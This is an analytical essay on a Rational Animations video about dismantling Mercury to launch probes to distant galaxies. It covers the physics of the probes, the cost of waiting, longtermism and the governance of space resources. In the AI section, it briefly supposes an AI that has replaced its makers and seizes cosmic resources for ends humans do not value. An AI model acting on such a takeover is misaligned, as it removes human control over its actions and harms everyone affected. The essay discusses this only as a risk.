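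The video puts the combined mass of the probes at 10¹¹ to 10¹² kg, which fits only the two lightest designs. The fusion probes of the six-hour launch would together weigh 2.3 × 10¹³ kg, which is still less than a billionth of Mercury's mass.

### Weaker rockets and slower probes

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as the other weak point. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, and the speed they assume for fusion exhaust is close to the maximum that the reaction's energy allows. The fusion designs that Bailer-Jones reviews aim for only 3.3% to 5% of light speed, and even these are far beyond current engineering.

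At 5%, a probe that can stop from 80% of light speed weighs 105,000 tonnes instead of 15, and the launches take almost five years of the swarm's output. At 3.3%, it weighs almost 9 billion tonnes, and the launches take about 400,000 years.

At a launch speed of 50% of light speed, the same two exhausts require probes of only 1.8 and 510 tonnes, and launching even the heavier ones takes only about seven hours of the swarm's output. However, the slower probes reach 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe can travel 86% farther if it stops every billion years to gather resources and relaunch, which would bring the total back to about 750 million.

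Fission looks much less suitable. More than half of the galaxies in that case are over 3 billion light-years away, so the trip takes at least 6 billion years. Half of any uranium-235 decays every 700 million years, which would leave less than 1% of the fuel on arrival. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of uranium. By the time the probe had burned down to one kilogram, too little to keep the reaction going, it would still be moving at 14% of light speed.

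Fusion has no such minimum, although the reaction in the paper is a poor choice. It combines deuterium with tritium and releases most of its energy in neutrons, which magnetic fields can't steer into an exhaust. Tritium also has a half-life of 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which Bailer-Jones describes as the better partner for deuterium because both products of that reaction are charged. But that reaction needs a higher temperature.

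The expansion of the universe slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it, which makes stopping easier. Armstrong and Sandberg don't include this effect in their probe masses. By the time distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe launched at 50% of light speed is passing nearby galaxies at 28%. With the paper's fission rocket, a probe would need a launch mass of about 40 kg to stop from that speed, compared with 31 tonnes to stop from 50%.

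Another way to save fuel is a magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged gas in the target galaxy. Sandberg cited an estimate that such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. In *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, Gros (2017) simulated how protons bounce off the loop and, in one comparison, found about a quarter of the braking area that the researchers Sandberg cited had estimated. Stopping near the closest star from just 10% of light speed would take a craft of about 1,500 tonnes.

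A probe entering a galaxy has much more room to brake, though, and a longer braking distance allows a lighter sail. Gros's formula, which is only approximate at this speed, gives a total mass of about 14 tonnes for a craft braking from 50% of light speed over 1,000 light-years. Several tonnes of that could be payload, whereas the 35-tonne fission probe has a payload of 30 grams. Braking would take roughly 10,000 years.

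But the gas that a sail brakes against usually contains dust. Hoang and colleagues' erosion rate implies that crossing 1,000 light-years of such gas would strip more than 10 cm from any exposed surface, even at 20% of light speed. The sail's wire would be less than a centimetre thick, so its shield would weigh several times as much as the loop, and the extra mass would require a larger loop. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) adds that a magnetic sail takes a long time to slow to orbital speed, and proposes finishing the braking with an electric sail, a grid of charged wires. Bailer-Jones expects either kind of sail to weigh tonnes, which is too heavy for the 5 kg antimatter probe but not for slower, heavier probes.

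## Why expand, and why now: the longtermist and AI arguments

The video ends with a call to start expanding, which the narrator supports with three claims:

1. Humanity could spread to the reachable galaxies using little energy, material and time by cosmic standards.
2. Space is expanding ever faster, so more and more galaxies pass out of reach.
3. Aliens may be taking galaxies as well.

"So, what are we waiting for?" asks the narrator in Rational Animations' script. The three claims justify expanding now only if filling the universe would be good and waiting would be worse than rushing, and the script states neither premise. Someone who accepts all three claims but thinks a universe full of people is no better than an empty one would see no reason to expand. Even someone who thinks a full universe is far better might want to wait if hurrying makes failure more likely. In an earlier video,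 the channel defended the first premise and argued against the second.

### The cost of waiting

A galaxy is out of reach if the space between it and the Milky Way is growing so fast that even light leaving here today would never arrive. Astronomers call the boundary beyond which this happens the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), it exists only in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, and it is now closer to us than most of the galaxies in very deep telescope images, such as the Hubble Deep Field. We see those galaxies by light they emitted long ago, but nothing we send now will reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light-years and calculates that less than 5% of the galaxies now observable are inside it.

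Ord also considers whether this is a reason to rush, and answers "Not really". The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These proportions are nearly the same for slower travel, so they apply roughly to the probes in the video. At half the speed of light, 116 million galaxies are in range, and about one moves out of range every half-century. Taking 13,000 years to disassemble Mercury, so that it stays cool, would lose less than three millionths of the total.

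In absolute terms the loss is still enormous. Ord puts it at three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. But Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. Counting galaxies instead of percentages leads to the same conclusion, as long as one counts the galaxies at risk as well as those lost by waiting. With about 20 billion galaxies at stake, a one-in-5-billion chance of losing everything means losing four galaxies on average, slightly more than are lost by waiting a year.

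All of this assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. Without lasting acceleration there would be no event horizon, and this reason for hurrying would disappear.

### Rivals in an empty sky

To sharpen the Fermi paradox, Armstrong and Sandberg ran their travel equations backwards and counted the galaxies from which probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from 2.57 million galaxies. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. Such early starts seem possible because many Earth-like planets are billions of years older than Earth.

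These numbers make it harder to explain the silence by self-destruction. Every civilization in millions of galaxies would have to destroy itself before launching its first probes, even though it might launch them only a few decades after inventing dangerous technology. Armstrong and Sandberg call this good news for humanity's prospects. They also point out that the sky may not be as empty as it looks, because astronomers would probably miss a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and a civilization could take over the cosmos discreetly with only slightly more effort than doing it openly.

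The narrator mentions another answer, Hanson's grabby aliens model. In this model, advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, so civilizations are extremely rare early in the universe's history and much more common later. Most of those 2.57 million galaxies may have had nobody in them two billion years ago. Once a civilization starts to spread at a large fraction of light speed, it arrives soon after the light that would have revealed it, and no new civilization like ours can evolve where it has arrived. Observers like us, who evolved somewhere it hasn't reached, should therefore expect to see an empty sky even if grabby aliens exist. The explanation works less well if civilizations tend to expand discreetly, because an empty sky is then weak evidence of how many there are.

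If the model is right, aliens do add to the cost of waiting, and it's possible to estimate by how much. Suppose that humanity and its neighbours on all sides expand at the same speed and stop where they meet, *t* years from now. If humanity starts *T* years late, each border ends up closer to home by half the distance the probes would have covered in that time. For short delays, the share of space lost is:

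share lost ≈ 1.5 × *T*/*t*

Under the model, humanity probably won't meet anyone for hundreds of millions of years. If *t* is 500 million years, humanity loses about one part in 330 million for each year of delay, which is 15 times Ord's figure for cosmic expansion alone. So the narrator is right that rivals leave humanity with less time, but losing 1% would still take more than three million years of delay.

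### Why fill the universe at all?

Armstrong and Sandberg give five motives for expanding, of which the video keeps only a version of the last:

- Some groups would want to settle space for its own sake, such as space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe.
- Others would want to get away from a dominant group. With a fast enough head start, the expansion of the universe would make them impossible to catch.
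- The dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere to prevent such escapes, even if it had no use for the galaxies.
- A civilization might spread out to survive supernovae or its own wars.
- It might want to stop other civilizations from getting there first.

This list of motives supports the Fermi argument, which requires only that someone would have wanted to expand. It supports the video's closing call much less, because a universe full of police probes guarding unused galaxies would satisfy two of the motives, yet hardly anyone would consider it a triumph.

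The channel's introduction to longtermism gives a better reason. It retells the argument of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Stars are shining on empty space, and a civilization could use that energy to support worthwhile lives. If an average star can sustain 10 billion people, the 10 trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, could sustain 10²³. By Bostrom's count, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss per second would be about 10²⁹. The narrator of the longtermism video gives 100 trillion lives per second for the biological case, which is too high. If each life lasts a century, the calculation gives about 30 trillion.

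Bostrom still argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades at most, while an existential catastrophe would lose the entire future. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and the longtermism video repeats this conclusion. By that ratio, starting a thousand years earlier would not be worthwhile if it raised the risk of catastrophe by even one in a million.

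That video also put off the question of whether humanity could expand so far, as "a topic for another video". *How to Take Over the Universe* takes up that question, but a viewer who sees only the later video gets the feasibility argument and the enthusiasm without the warning about risk. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument would answer "what are we waiting for?" by saying that humanity should first make sure it doesn't ruin its chances.

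Expansion could lower some risks. Ord expects a civilization spread over many stars and galaxies to survive disasters much better than one on a single planet. This is a good reason to want some settlements fairly soon, but a weaker reason to send probes to billions of galaxies, because the first few independent settlements provide most of the protection, and none of them helps against a danger that travels with the probes.

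Not everyone thinks it is a loss if potential people never exist. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, so leaving a galaxy empty wrongs nobody. Bostrom thinks people with this view should balance safety against speed, because faster progress might let those alive today live long enough to benefit from space settlement. But faster progress in medicine would help them most, because even at nearly the speed of light, a probe would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

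### AI and the most important century

The idea that any of this is urgent within a human lifetime comes from an earlier Rational Animations video, not from *How to Take Over the Universe*. The earlier video, released in July 2022, is about "The Most Important Century", a series of posts by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the channel's main funder. He reviewed the video's script, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote several paragraphs of it.

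The case starts with economic history. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which meant more food and goods, which in turn supported more people. This loop sped up growth until falling birth rates broke it. The narrator then imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies people. If a society could copy its best scientists, the loop would start again and growth could explode. AI that could do research would have the same effect, and would also think faster and copy itself over the internet. Humans or their descendants would then probably settle the galaxy and beyond. The future "could be extremely bright", or it could be full of horrors if the AI didn't share human values.

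The video took its date from a forecast by Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could automate research, using the human brain as a rough guide to the model's size, and then projected when that much computation would become affordable. She arrived at a 50% chance by 2052. She was most uncertain about how much trial and error the model would need, which could range from about as much experience as a child gets to as much as evolution needed.

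Some forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing to stop it. In the scenario, they delay it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and it comes from a single group. Still, its default date is 22 years earlier than Cotra's midpoint, even though superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than hers.

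This matters to the Mercury plan because its timeline starts only once the machines exist. If AI produces them within decades, rather than the few millennia that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed, people alive now may have to decide what to do with the solar system.

AI also changes who might do the expanding. The engineering is the same whatever the probes are for, so an AI that had replaced its makers could take Mercury apart and launch probes at every reachable galaxy just as well as humanity could. It could then fill those galaxies with things that no human would value. AI takeover is therefore also a poor explanation of the Fermi paradox, because if civilizations tended to lose control of their machines, we might expect to see the machines.

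### Who would control the galaxies

Even if aliens and the expansion of the universe give humanity little reason to hurry, competition between humans might. Suppose two powers both start mining Mercury, each doubling its collectors every seven months, as the 31-year schedule requires. A one-year head start gives the leader 3.3 times as many collectors as its rival from then on. If neither interferes with the other, the leader ends up with about three-quarters of the planet. A one-year delay could therefore decide who gets most of the solar system, even though it would make almost no difference on a cosmic scale.

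Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. In its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and they list races to grab resources in space among the resulting challenges. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that a country or company could use the solar system's resources alone to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nearly all usable resources lie beyond the solar system, so decisions about who owns them are "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen".

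Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider whether the leader in space could lock rivals out by taking the best orbits and lunar sites, or by shooting down rockets at launch. According to their abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, they think growth in space has about an 85% chance of giving the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance of giving it a decisive one. These are judgements, and 5% is a lot when permanent control is at stake. The starting positions are also very unequal. In a Forethought podcast, Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

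One response is to agree on limits before anyone has a clear lead. *How to make the future better* suggests bans on owning certain quantities of space resources, or a rule that countries must get multilateral approval first. Some of these limits could apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may be more willing to give up claims to space resources while the gains still look remote, but the agreement will be hardest to keep once those gains are within reach.

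A peaceful division could also be unfair. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would forever preserve the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI, with a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards.

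### Can anyone predict the effects?

The most popular comment under the longtermism video said that the world is too chaotic for anyone to know what an action will do in a million years. Rational Animations replied in August 2022 with a video about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Its narrator points to people who shaped the distant future on purpose. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for two centuries, and by 1990 the funds had grown to $5 million and $2.3 million. This evidence is weak, because we mostly remember the plans that worked, and two centuries is far shorter than a journey between galaxies.

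The narrator also argues that the present is unusual. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶ times larger, far more than the available atoms could support. Growth this fast must therefore be a brief phase, and choices made during it may shape much of what follows. That seems right, but it shows only that present choices could have large effects, not whether those effects would be good.

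MacAskill's best reply is to look for actions that turn out well in far more futures than they turn out badly. His example is replacing fossil fuels, which saves lives now and leaves some coal in the ground for survivors who might have to rebuild industry after a collapse. Launching probes at every galaxy does poorly on this test. Its physical effects are unusually easy to predict, since most probes either arrive or hit dust, but whether their arrival would be good depends on who sends them and what they build, and nobody knows that yet.

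### Conflict, suffering and copied mistakes

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have argued that settling space could make humanity less safe. Deudney worries that the technology for moving large objects through space would also work as a weapon. Torres argues that settlements would diverge in values and even biology, and that no government could keep the peace across the distances between them.

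Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, raises similar worries even for a universe where defence is easier than attack. Settlers could waste whole stars racing each other to the next galaxy. One reckless settlement might trigger a physical disaster that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows this. A cruel one could create enormous suffering that its neighbours could not stop. Each of these may be very unlikely in any given star system, but Delaney and Taylor think that across billions of galaxies, some settlement is bound to go wrong.

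That conclusion depends partly on how far settlements drift from the civilization that founded them. Armstrong and Sandberg expect little drift because their plan reaches every star in about two rounds of copying, while hopping from star to star takes many. But in the video, each probe restarts a civilization, and a civilization can change greatly in a billion years even if the probe that founded it was a perfect copy.

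Delaney and Taylor propose that every probe carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that enforces a short list of rules in the new settlement and puts a copy of itself on any probe the settlement launches. The nightwatchman resembles the 2013 police probes but has narrower duties. They admit that the proposal could lock in bad rules forever, and that a single bug could affect every settlement. They would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the rules on the list.

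Bad rules are part of a broader objection, that settlers could irreversibly spread our moral errors throughout the universe. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that almost every past society made serious moral errors, such as slavery, and that ours is probably making some too. Delaney and Taylor propose delaying the launches until people have had time to reflect. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year delay would put one in every 5 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

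It would be hard to make everyone wait, because any group that controlled a millionth of a finished swarm could launch a fusion probe about every 14 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a group that wants to escape needs only a few probes.
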